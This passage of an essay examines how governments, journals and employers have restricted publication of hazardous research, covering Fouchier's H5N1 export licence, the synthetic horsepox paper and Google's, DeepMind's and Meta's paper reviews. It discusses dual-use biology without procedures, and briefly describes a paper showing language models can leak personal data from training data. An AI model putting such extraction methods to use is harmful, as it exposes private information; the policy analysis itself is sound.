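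Fouchier openly announced his refusal in advance and gave his reasons. He soon told NPR he had other options. He could ask a court to settle the question before he submitted, but he expected that to take another year, and *Nature* would then probably publish Kawaoka's paper without waiting for his. He could also apply for a licence and file a protest at the same time, which the government had indicated he should prepare to do. He still preferred to submit without permission if the government would not lift the restriction, but said the choice was not his alone. He would discuss it with his team and the medical centre's board after officials met scientists and security experts in The Hague on 23 April.

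After that meeting Fouchier applied for the licence, though he maintained that he did not need one. Bleker granted it on 27 April. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the minister cited freedom of research, health and safety, the American board's advice, and the US government's decision to follow that advice. The paper appeared in *Science* in June, a month after *Nature* published Kawaoka's.

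It is unclear from the published accounts why Fouchier changed his mind. The threat of prison, the risk of falling behind Kawaoka and the views of his employer are all plausible reasons. By then he also had less to gain by refusing to apply. NIH had endorsed publication on 20 April, and he said afterwards that it would have been "strange" for the Dutch government to deny the licence. Applying let the government decide before the paper came out and kept his objection on record, but it also helped to set the precedent he had said he wanted to avoid.

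### Two court rulings and no answer

Erasmus Medical Center filed a formal objection and went to court after the government rejected it in December 2012. Its lawyer argued that both exemptions applied because the experimental methods were already well known and the group had only wanted to understand how a flu virus becomes transmissible between mammals. Fouchier told CIDRAP for *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) that the EU list was long and hundreds of papers a year would need permits if the government was right. He also thought the list made little sense as a guide to biological weapons. It did not mention H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had killed 43 people that year.

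On 20 September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland ruled for the government. The regulation's priority was to stop the spread of weapons, so the court read the exemptions narrowly. It found that the study went beyond what was already public, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as a sign that it was new. It also held that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research. The court added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because that would undermine states' duty under a UN Security Council resolution to stop biological weapons from spreading.

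The court's last point is the most convincing, since export controls would achieve very little if authors could exempt themselves. Its treatment of basic research is weaker. Almost every experiment has an immediate practical goal, such as making a cell divide or a virus spread, even when its purpose is to learn something fundamental. If the immediate goal decides the matter, little laboratory work could count as basic. The court's argument on the public-domain exemption was stronger than the opposing one, though it means that the exemption will rarely apply to a new paper.

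Erasmus appealed, and in 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. (Enemark dates the decision to 18 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July.) The judges held that the government should not have considered Fouchier's complaint, and that the lower court should not have ruled on it, because he had applied for a licence and received it. He had therefore suffered no damage for a court to remedy and no longer had a legal interest in the case.

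Fouchier applied for the licence under protest, which got the paper published but also prevented a ruling on whether he had needed to apply. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. According to Van der Bruggen, neither court dealt with publication in a journal based in the EU. As in the Bernstein case over encryption, years of litigation ended without settling what authors had to do.

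The Dutch government nevertheless believed that the proceedings had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that authors still had to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. This is better legal advice than Fouchier had acted on, but it is hard for a scientist to follow when a rival is about to publish. Enemark considers the uncertainty highly unsatisfactory, because a researcher who guesses wrong could face prison. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed an independent commission that scientists could consult during a project. The government rejected the idea in 2014, saying its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

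### What a licence can control after a talk

By the time the licence became an issue, Fouchier had described his result in Malta, and *Science*, NIH and the American board had all received his earlier draft. He told NPR that seeking permission to submit data he had already submitted seemed "a senseless enterprise". The Dutch government could not get that draft back, and he believed *Science* was free to publish it. But the journal had held the paper during the reviews, and Fouchier now wanted to publish the revised version. The licence could delay publication largely because he and the journal were willing to wait.

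The talk had already revealed the most important fact, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and no licence could undo that. This was an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The licence could still cover the full written account. Fouchier and two colleagues argued that this hardly mattered, because anyone with bad intentions could find the methods in earlier publications. Enemark answers that a paper also gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, so a reader needs less time and skill to use it. Withholding the paper would therefore hinder an amateur more than an expert, who might be able to reconstruct much of it.

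A licence can also limit what an author says later. The Dutch restrictions kept Fouchier from discussing his results freely, and Van der Bruggen says he stopped talking about the disputed details. Kawaoka, who was not subject to the Dutch restrictions, presented his work at a meeting in London after the March vote. Such limits are hard to apply to routine scientific work. Van der Bruggen thought it "a bit ridiculous" to expect researchers to get a licence before attending a conference or sending an email.

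It was never clear whether the Malta talk had broken the law. When Ormel raised the possibility in parliament, Bleker said that it could have but that he couldn't judge. Later in the debate he said he knew of no such conference. Because Malta is in the EU, the talk was an export only under something like Bleker's broad reading, in which an international audience would be enough. Fouchier's August submission to an American journal fitted the definition better. He told NPR that if the law really applied to his work, "we can already be prosecuted". A prosecution might have made later speakers more careful, but it could not have undone the disclosure in Malta.

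The government had most control when it could choose the recipients. For the WHO meeting in Geneva in February, Bleker had issued a licence that let Fouchier share the technology with 19 people, identified by name and position. The organisers had to take back any information they handed out, and a Dutch official supervised. Enemark proposes a similar permit for disputed papers. The author would send the findings to an approved list of foreign scientists instead of publishing them. Enemark accepts that recipients could forward the material, but expects that far fewer people would see it than if a major journal printed it. But Fouchier once estimated that he could have shared his findings with more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts, and nobody could supervise that many people as closely as the 19 in Geneva.

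## The synthetic horsepox paper and its route to publication

The Dutch government could demand an export licence from Fouchier because H5N1 was on a list of controlled viruses. Horsepox was missing from the corresponding US and international lists in 2016, when the virologists David Evans and Ryan Noyce, of the University of Alberta in Canada, made the virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, and scientists believe it is extinct in nature. But it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before vaccination wiped it out. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are supposed to hold smallpox virus, but anyone who could build it from DNA would not need access to either.

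The main hazard was therefore what the work could teach other people. Its authors, Noyce and Evans (2018), acknowledge in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used for smallpox. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company that hoped to develop a new smallpox vaccine, paid for the project. *PLOS ONE* published the paper on the synthesis on 19 January 2018, after two leading journals had reportedly turned it down.

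### What the authors disclosed

Evans told the World Health Organization about the project before and after he did the work. In 2015 he served on a WHO group studying how DNA technology might affect the ability to recreate smallpox. He noted on his conflict-of-interest form that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a pox virus, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). In November 2016 he described the finished virus to WHO's committee on smallpox research, which he had belonged to since 2001. The talk was a last-minute addition to the agenda. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending his first meeting, called the project "a unilateral act".

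Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made a similar complaint in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018). He objects that Evans did not seek the committee's approval and told it about the work only once it was complete. Evans says of WHO, "They knew I was doing this." The 2015 form partly supports him, since it gave WHO notice that a project might happen. But it went to a different group, concerned his outside interests, and was not a request for approval. Still, the committee's permission is required for research on smallpox virus, not on its relatives, so Evans seems to have had no duty to seek it.

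In Canada, Noyce and Evans obtained their institution's approval, and the university's lawyers checked whether publication would break any laws, which is a narrower question than whether it was wise. Four federal agencies also evaluated the paper at the authors' request. Noyce and Evans don't report what the agencies concluded, though Evans said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* that federal advisers had approved the work. Evans himself had doubts about the official review, and Inglesby quotes a WHO report in which he says the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of regulating such a project.

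The horsepox team disclosed its work, so WHO, Canadian officials and the journals could all learn what it had made and why it might be dangerous. The case concerns gaps in the rules and the submission of one paper to successive journals, not concealment.

The authors were less reliable about whether they had to synthesise the virus. Their paper described the only known specimen of horsepox as "unavailable for investigation". NPR found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a sample, and Evans acknowledged that the agency would have supplied it for research. He asked about it in 2014 but did not pursue it because he feared that a forgotten restriction might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix and a coauthor, said he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known he could get a natural one. He said the company learned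 of the CDC sample in February 2017, eleven months before the paper appeared.

The sample affected the case for the experiment, because a reviewer who believes a virus has no other source will see more value in making it. It made no difference to how dangerous the published instructions were. In their later reply, Noyce and Evans gave "commercial freedom to operate" as one advantage of synthesis.

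### Why US policy did not reach the work

A private company paid for the research, a Canadian laboratory did it, and horsepox was not on the list of agents in the US policy on dual-use research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, pointed out that the policy would probably not have applied even to a federally funded project in the United States.

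The policy covered only certain kinds of experiment on 15 named agents. One kind was the resurrection of an extinct pathogen, which is how most people would describe the Alberta team's work. Smallpox virus was one of the 15 agents, but horsepox virus was not, and the policy did not cover unlisted viruses, however closely they resembled listed ones.

In *Policy Case Study*, a 2018 study for the US Air Force Academy, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues asked what would have happened if an American group had synthesised horsepox. They concluded that the biosecurity rules, as written, would not have applied. A 2017 policy on potential pandemic pathogens covered agents likely to spread widely and cause serious illness in people, and it excluded some work on vaccines. A federal law against making smallpox virus probably didn't extend to horsepox either. A company following the voluntary guidance on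 DNA orders might have questioned the order because of its similarity to smallpox, but could still have filled it if the customer proved legitimate.

Berger and colleagues found that other rules probably would have led to a review. A university biosafety committee would have considered the risk of accidental exposure, at least if the university received federal money. An animal-care committee might have examined the tests on mice and asked where the virus came from. Berger and colleagues take this as a sign that the existing system can detect risky research if institutions implement it well.

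Inglesby argues that the greatest risk came from the information in the paper. Biosafety committees, however, mainly protect laboratory staff and the surrounding community, and animal-care committees protect the animals. Under the US rules, a biosafety committee would have considered the risk from publication only if its institution chose to go further than federal policy required. The project could therefore have passed every compulsory review without anyone asking whether the methods should be published.

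Canadian rules were broader in that they required laboratories to submit a plan for identifying and managing research with dual-use potential, and the University of Alberta had submitted one. Inglesby complained that neither the university nor the regulators had published details of how they reviewed the horsepox proposal.

Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the US policy of July 2026 can apply to any biological agent if the research could have sufficiently harmful results, so it no longer depends mainly on a list. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must also monitor some of the research that other funders pay for. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the policy bans federal funding for reviving extinct pathogens, but that controls on privately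 funded research would need legislation from Congress. A private company that paid a Canadian laboratory for such work would therefore probably still be outside the policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* identifies the same gap in coverage in the new federal rules on checking DNA orders.

Even a ban on reviving extinct pathogens would not cover some closely related work. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had also synthesised vaccinia, which is not extinct and is the virus in older smallpox vaccines. Koblentz, in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that this second announcement received almost no attention.

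### Two refusals and an acceptance

No journal had accepted the horsepox paper by July 2017, according to *Scientists bring back extinct horsepox virus in lab, raising important biosecurity questions* (2017). The next month, Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) reported that two leading journals had rejected it. The article predicted that the research would most likely be published anyway, as the H5N1 papers had been.

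NPR, which has the most direct account of why the first journals declined, reports that a couple of them did not want the manuscript and that at least one noted it would raise biosecurity concerns. In Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight*, Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefence programme at George Mason University, also attributes the refusals at least partly to biosecurity concerns. Neither account names the journals or quotes their letters, so the evidence supports only the claim that worry about misuse contributed to at least one refusal.

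An editor may have rejected the paper without thinking it too dangerous for anyone to publish. Editors also decline papers because a difficult review would take too much time, or because the findings are not new enough for a leading journal. Evans told CIDRAP that everything his team had described was already well known in the field. If he was right, the paper was less hazardous than its critics feared, but also less attractive to editors looking for new findings.

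*PLOS ONE* sent the paper to its publisher's dual-use committee, a panel of PLOS editors and outside experts. The chairman, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus specialist at Arizona State University who also sat on WHO's smallpox committee. He told NPR that he knew Evans well. He and about half a dozen others discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks and agreed unanimously that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. They did not consult outside security experts because, McFadden said, they felt they had enough expertise among themselves.

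Arturo Casadevall, editor-in-chief of *mBio*, disagreed with that approach. He argued that scientists who understand an experiment may not know how others could misuse it, and he wanted a national board that editors could consult. *Science* had referred Fouchier's paper to NIH, which funded the work, but the horsepox project had no US government funder.

Several people, including Inglesby and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, wrote to PLOS before publication. One letter contained a request to hold back some details to allow time for a wider discussion. Ron Atlas, a member of the committee, told NPR that he didn't see the letters until a few days before the paper came out, and that he doubted they would have changed his opinion of the research. But whether to delay some details is a separate question from whether the research was worthwhile, and in its public statement PLOS explained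 only why the committee supported publication.

PLOS was at least unusual in having a committee. *One Study, Two Paths* describes an earlier survey in which the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, about 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor seemed to think "dual use" meant applying two methods of peer review. In 2021 *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* still found written policies at only a minority of journals.

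### The dispute over novelty and benefit

The PLOS committee gave two main reasons for its decision. It concluded that the study used known methods and provided no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". It also expected benefits, especially for vaccine development.

Koblentz rejected both. He argued that the authors had solved several problems that nobody working on this family of viruses had solved before, and had produced by far the largest synthetic virus yet. He also thought the word "specifically" was falsely reassuring. Evans had told WHO that his result was "a stark demonstration" that someone could do the same with smallpox virus.

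Noyce and Evans answered that capable scientists did not need a blueprint, because earlier papers already contained the important knowledge. They added that the work was still difficult and required advanced training, unpublished know-how and facilities that few people have. These points cover experts who could manage without the paper and amateurs who could not use it. They apply less well to the kind of reader Inglesby was worried about, a laboratory with trained staff that has never built a virus of this kind.

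Experts disagreed about how much such a laboratory would gain. Endy told NPR that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do, but declined to say which. Thiel, who had been the paper's academic editor, argued in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) that the publication made no major difference to the likelihood of someone recreating smallpox, but he was also defending a decision he had taken part in. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, expected the work to remain technically difficult after publication, which would rule out some malicious actors but not all.

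Koblentz seems right that the committee's statement understated what was new, because a method that uses familiar techniques can still save the next person months of failed attempts. Inglesby said that even if the advance was small, it was unwise to put full instructions in one manuscript. How much the paper helped anyone towards making smallpox remains uncertain, since the people best able to judge have good reasons not to explain their views in detail.

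*A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. Koblentz pointed out that the United States already stockpiled a newer vaccine without the heart problems associated with an older one. In 2017 the government had signed a contract worth up to $532 million for more of it. Tonix still had a financial incentive to try. If US regulators approved its vaccine, the company could receive a voucher for faster review of another drug and sell the voucher, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars.

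Noyce and Evans replied that exploring another smallpox vaccine was reasonable because there was no consensus on whether the world needed one. They also expected synthetic viruses to help researchers develop cancer treatments and vaccines for other diseases. This broader defence is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a single product, but a general hope for better tools could justify almost any experiment in the field. Evans himself was unsure about the vaccine and told NPR that he could argue either side, depending on the day.

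The stated purpose also varied with the audience. Berger and colleagues note that Evans told WHO he had wanted to show synthesis was feasible, while other public accounts presented the virus as a possible vaccine. The University of Alberta's *Creation of synthetic horsepox virus could lead to more effective smallpox vaccine* (2018) put the vaccine in its headline. As with Fouchier, both aims could be sincere, and both were public. But Inglesby objected to treating the demonstration as a reason in itself, because a scientist could then justify creating a new danger simply to prove it was possible.

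### Why a second journal's approval is ambiguous

Submitting a rejected paper elsewhere is normal in science. Evans and his colleagues were seeking publication after the press had reported the rejections, unlike an investigator who hides one ethics board's refusal from the next. Resubmission protects authors from careless, biased or overly cautious editors, but it also gives a paper that nobody should publish several chances to be accepted.

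When two journals refuse a paper and a third accepts it, an outsider can't tell from that sequence whether the first two were too strict or the third was too lax. Suppose, for illustration, that a paper is too dangerous to publish and each journal has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting it. If the journals decide independently, an author willing to try three has about a 49% chance of getting it published, and one willing to try ten has about an 89% chance. Now suppose the paper is safe, but each journal has a 50% chance of refusing it out of excessive caution. The first two journals will then both refuse it a quarter of the time.

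In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), Gregory Lewis asked whether the case was an example of the "unilateralist's curse". This is the tendency for a harmful action to happen when many people can each take it alone, because only one of them has to misjudge the risk. Lewis applied the idea to scientists choosing experiments, and it also fits journals. Inglesby observed that several journals might reject a paper over safety concerns, but an author needs only one to accept it. He saw the same problem between countries, since one government could approve research that another had refused as too risky.

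The reasons for each decision are better evidence than the order of the decisions. The PLOS committee had expertise in poxviruses and gave its reasons publicly, which counts in its favour, but it lacked independent security advice and its chairman knew the lead scientist well. The first journals may have recognised a danger that the committee missed, or they may have avoided a troublesome manuscript. Finding out would require the journals' letters and a record of the committee's discussions. Inglesby asked for the committee's discussions to be made public.

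More refusals might not have kept the work private. Lederman told NPR that Tonix needed to publish in order to communicate with investors and partners, and that a patent application would have made everything public anyway.

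## Google's review of AI papers and the tighter company rules that followed

An employer has more power over authors than a journal does, because it can forbid its scientists to publish anywhere and fire those who publish anyway. In 2020 Google began to use this power more actively over its AI researchers.

Google already had a standard review of papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets, and it added a second check for "sensitive topics". Three employees said the new policy began in June 2020, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of listed subjects. These included face analysis, the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation, and studies of bias in Google's own services.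 China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, insurance, religion and self-driving vehicles were also on the list.

A hazard reviewer would ask about some of these subjects. A better way to recognise faces, for example, could help a government track its critics. It is harder to see how papers on insurance or the oil industry would endanger the public. Google wrote on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", a list that combines harm to Google with harm to other people. The choice of reviewers also suggests that the company was worried about itself. Lawyers and publicists know how a paper could embarrass their employer or get it sued, but they have no special knowledge of how a reader might misuse the findings.

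### Softer wording at the reviewer's request

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before its publication in the summer of 2020, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the "real challenges". The draft included concerns that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. In the published version, the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google products. The paper was published without credit to any Google researcher, and reporters could not find out why.

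Fouchier and other authors who faced questions about reframing were suspected of describing their work in milder terms to satisfy a reviewer. At Google, the authors had written the risks down and the reviewer wanted milder terms. Both practices may give readers the same false impression, since the edit at Google did not make recommendation systems any less likely to spread disinformation. But an author who reframes a paper may also deceive the reviewer, whereas Google's reviewers had seen the original wording and only the public had not.

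In a paper on AI and foreign languages, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to. The third paper, "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", showed that an AI model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The draft explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The authors removed that part after company reviews that involved more than 100 emails. In February 2021 one of them, Nicholas Carlini, wrote to hundreds of colleagues to complain of "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) quotes his objection to lawyers who made academics replace words like "concern" and "worrying" with nicer-sounding ones.

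The training-data paper is the closest of the three to hazard research, since an attacker might use such a method to obtain private information. A reviewer worried about attackers would have considered cutting the method and keeping the warning. Google's reviewers had part of the warning cut and left the finding in. They may have had a respectable reason, since lawyers generally don't want staff to publish legal opinions that an opponent could quote in court, and computer scientists are not experts on European privacy law. But that reason concerns the company's exposure to lawsuits and is unrelated to misuse.

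### The history of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The best-known dispute over Google's review concerned "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". On 8 September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, messaged Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru asked whether she knew of any papers on the risks of large language models, which generate text by predicting which words come next. Bender knew of none and proposed that they write one together, according to her timeline in *When the media comes calling* (Bender, 2022). Two days later Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student, joined them, and Bender sent Gebru an outline. They aimed for the 7 October deadline of an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Mitchell and three other Google researchers joined on 15 September, bringing the number of authors to seven.

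"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" surveyed earlier research and reported no experiments. It argued that language models use a lot of energy and money, learn from more text than anyone can check, draw researchers away from other approaches, and produce fluent writing that can fool people. The authors called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together language from its training data without reference to meaning. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine relied on one of its own language models.

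Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, recalls that the paper cleared Google's internal approval process before submission and that the authors also sent it to more than 30 people for comments. On 18 November Google told its researchers to retract the paper or take their names off it. Bender says they received no specific feedback and no request for changes. Gebru pushed back and asked what Google objected to. In an internal email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she asked colleagues whether they knew of anyone else who had received comments on a paper in a "privileged and confidential" HR document. Google may therefore have written down some objections, but in a form that the authors could hardly answer or use in a revision.

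Gebru's employment ended on 2 December. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff she had said she would resign unless the company met certain conditions, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday and Google had fired her. The company cut off her email before she returned from holiday. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Within days, someone leaked the internally approved draft to Reddit.

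The conference accepted the paper later that month. The main reviewers had finished their reports before the story broke, so they had not learned the authors' names from the publicity. The final version, submitted in January 2021, named four authors. Bender and McMillan-Major appeared under the University of Washington, and Gebru under Black in AI, a group she had cofounded. The fourth was "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious play on the name of Margaret Mitchell, who still worked at Google. The other three Google researchers were not listed, though Bender credited them by name in a talk the following year. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, after she began documenting its treatment of Gebru and calling for an apology. Bender presented the paper in March.

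### Google's objection to the paper's quality

Dean gave his reasons in an email that he later put online. He wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it "ignored too much relevant research", including recent work on making language models more energy efficient and less biased. He also complained that the authors had given Google only a day to review it, and said the company wanted its internal review to rival that of journals.

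This could be a fair criticism, because a survey that leaves out attempts to solve a problem can make the problem look worse than it is. But MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* describes a draft that had 128 references, covered several efforts to reduce the costs and measure the bias of language models, and argued that these had not gone far enough. Bender said she was very open to adding other references. A referee with Dean's complaint would normally ask for a revision, and the authors had until January to make one.

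Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, doubted that the company usually reviewed papers this way. He said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures and had never judged how well he covered earlier research. The complaint about a single day's notice and Bender's statement that the paper had cleared review could both be true, since someone at Google could have approved it within the day. If so, whoever approved it was partly to blame for the haste.

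Google's demand is better evidence of what the company wanted than the arguments about references. Google would have let the paper appear without its researchers' names. Removing names does not change a paper's content, so it could not have protected anyone from dangerous information. A company might make this demand because it thinks a paper is poor or because it dislikes what the paper implies about its products. Dean's stated reasons did not include any risk of misuse. Reporters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

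### What the outside coauthors made possible

The paper was still published because two of its authors did not work for Google. The company could order its own staff to withdraw, but it had no authority over Bender, who had tenure and spoke freely to reporters while asking them not to name her colleagues at Google. In 1977, Martin Hellman had similarly given his students' talks because a professor was better able to take the risk.

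Nobody recruited Bender to get round Google's refusal, though an outside coauthor can serve that purpose. She had suggested the paper and outlined it more than two months before Google objected. Publishing under the remaining names did not defy the company either, because Google had offered the removal of names as an alternative to retraction. Only Mitchell's pseudonym tested the limits of the order. It was a small and very open use of a gap, since it kept her real name and employer off the paper but let anyone in the field recognise her.

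The case would look different if the Google researchers had written the paper alone and then found a professor to publish it after the order came. The published author list might have been much the same, and an outsider would have needed the correspondence to know which had happened. In this case, Bender gave CNN the messages from September with Gebru's consent, and CNN's fact checker insisted on screenshots.

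The arrangement allowed the paper to be published, but three researchers lost public credit for their work, and Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs.

### Why a reputational review weakens a real hazard finding

The known cases suggest that Google's review protected its reputation at least as much as public safety. The reported edits toned down criticism of Google's products or reduced legal risks, and none removed information that could help someone do harm. Reporters learned of these edits from internal messages and from people involved, some of whom were unhappy, so they may have missed safety edits that nobody objected to.

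Using the same review to protect a company's reputation and to catch dangerous research does damage even if each edit can be defended, because researchers usually hear the decision and only part of the reason. Suppose a company blocks 20 papers a year as "sensitive", 18 because they would embarrass it and two because they describe a dangerous technique. A researcher who knows these proportions and gets a refusal without reasons should infer a one in ten chance that the paper is dangerous. If an outside coauthor then publishes it in good faith, this will usually do no harm, but occasionally it will release something that should have stayed private.

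The company could prevent this by explaining which refusals are about danger. But fully explaining a hazard may reveal it, which is why the NSA would not tell Hellman which subjects to avoid. Reviewers therefore depend most on authors' trust when they have found something serious, and authors will trust them less if earlier refusals turned out to be about publicity. In November 2020 Bender knew that Google wanted her colleagues' names removed and, by her account, had no specific explanation of why. If the company had found a real danger in the paper, she would have had little reason to suspect that.

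Mitchell had warned of this loss of trust before Google fired her, saying that if researchers could not publish for reasons unrelated to high-quality peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". An academic conference also suspended Google's sponsorship after the two women left. Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit* described the suspension as the first tentative sign of an academic backlash.

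### Embargoes at DeepMind and added review at Meta

Google managers told staff in February 2021 that they would change the review process, but researchers were still complaining that October. In an interview relayed by The Next Web (2021), one of them said that lawyers who knew little about the technology went through papers "like English undergrads reading a poem" and crossed out references to "fairness" and "bias". The same person alleged that reviewers had told scientists to change their results. That would be far worse than a change of tone, but the claim is anonymous and retold in an article openly hostile to Google.

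Four years later, the main reported reason for restricting papers was competition. Google had merged its Brain laboratory with DeepMind, its London-based AI company, in 2023. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former scientists in a spring 2025 report that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the central rule as a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

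DeepMind blocked other papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. Managers also stopped some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems because they did not want to appear "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI's models among these systems. All these accounts come from the same newspaper investigation, so their agreement does not make the claims more certain. But DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, and said that it remained committed to publishing research and that the update would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

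Few people would object to a company keeping a commercially valuable technique secret, but papers on weaknesses in AI systems are harder to judge. Delaying such a paper may be responsible disclosure, of the kind Cisco wanted from Michael Lynn. According to the reports, however, DeepMind stopped some of them because of how they would look. A researcher there who is told to hold back a security paper would have trouble knowing whether the delay protects users or avoids offending a competitor.

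Meta made a similar change in autumn 2025 at FAIR, the research laboratory Yann LeCun cofounded in 2013. The Information reported that FAIR's researchers would have to submit their work for an additional review before publishing it. Some saw this as a restriction on a freedom they used to have. Meta wanted the laboratory to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing work that could help competitors. As reported, neither company's rules were mainly a response to the danger of misuse.

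### Whether researchers left or published elsewhere

*Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) gives the clearest first-hand account of someone leaving over these rules. Carlini moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, a competing AI company, in March 2025, after seven years at Google. He writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that he no longer felt able to do the work he thought most important. He believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of publicity and legal hedging. He says he had managed to publish only through a "willingness to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

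This is the closest a DeepMind author has come to admitting a workaround, but Carlini chose to keep the details private. He may have argued with reviewers until they gave in, which is tiring but legitimate, or published without clearance.

He chose Anthropic partly because he understood that it treats safety work as research and publishes it, while keeping its work on better models and products private. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. Separating the two kinds of work would remove one cause of distrust, because a company could no longer delay a safety paper for competitive reasons. Safety papers would still need hazard review, since a paper about a security flaw can be the kind most useful to an attacker.

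Others left DeepMind for similar reasons, according to ITdaily's summary of the *Financial Times* report. One unnamed researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer". There is weaker evidence that publication rules drove a wider wave of departures. Nolan reports an analysis by the firm Zeki Data, which found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But the comparison starts almost two years before the newspaper reported those rules, and staff also mentioned low morale, higher pay elsewhere and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Fortune (2026) adds delayed models and a fight with employees over defence contracts. About a fifth of those who left in the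 latest 12 months went to Meta, which had tightened its own rules, so most of them were probably not looking for freedom to publish.

The earlier resignations at Google were mainly related to the dismissals. At least two engineers resigned in protest over Gebru's treatment, and research manager Samy Bengio resigned in April 2021. Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* places his departure after the dismissals but includes no explanation from him.

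LeCun's case is also ambiguous. The changes at FAIR bothered him so much that he told colleagues in September 2025 that perhaps he should quit as its chief scientist. He later left to start a company, but by then he had several other reasons to leave. Thubron reports in *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave company* that Meta had laid off about 600 people in its AI groups that October, with FAIR among the worst affected. In an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun complained about his new, much younger boss and about Meta's commitment to large language models, which he considers a dead end. He also suspected that many people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying so in public.

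None of these accounts identifies a DeepMind or FAIR researcher who gave a blocked paper to an outside coauthor, or who resigned to publish one, as Lynn did to give his talk. The embargo delayed papers, as intended. Anyone who had secretly got round the rules would have good reason not to tell a reporter, and some former employees may have felt unable to discuss the review. In autumn 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain protested against a contract clause that barred them from criticising Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that an executive promised on 30 October not to enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifelong ban for new employees, but it remains in existing contracts.

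## Presenting AI attacks and surveillance research as protective or neutral

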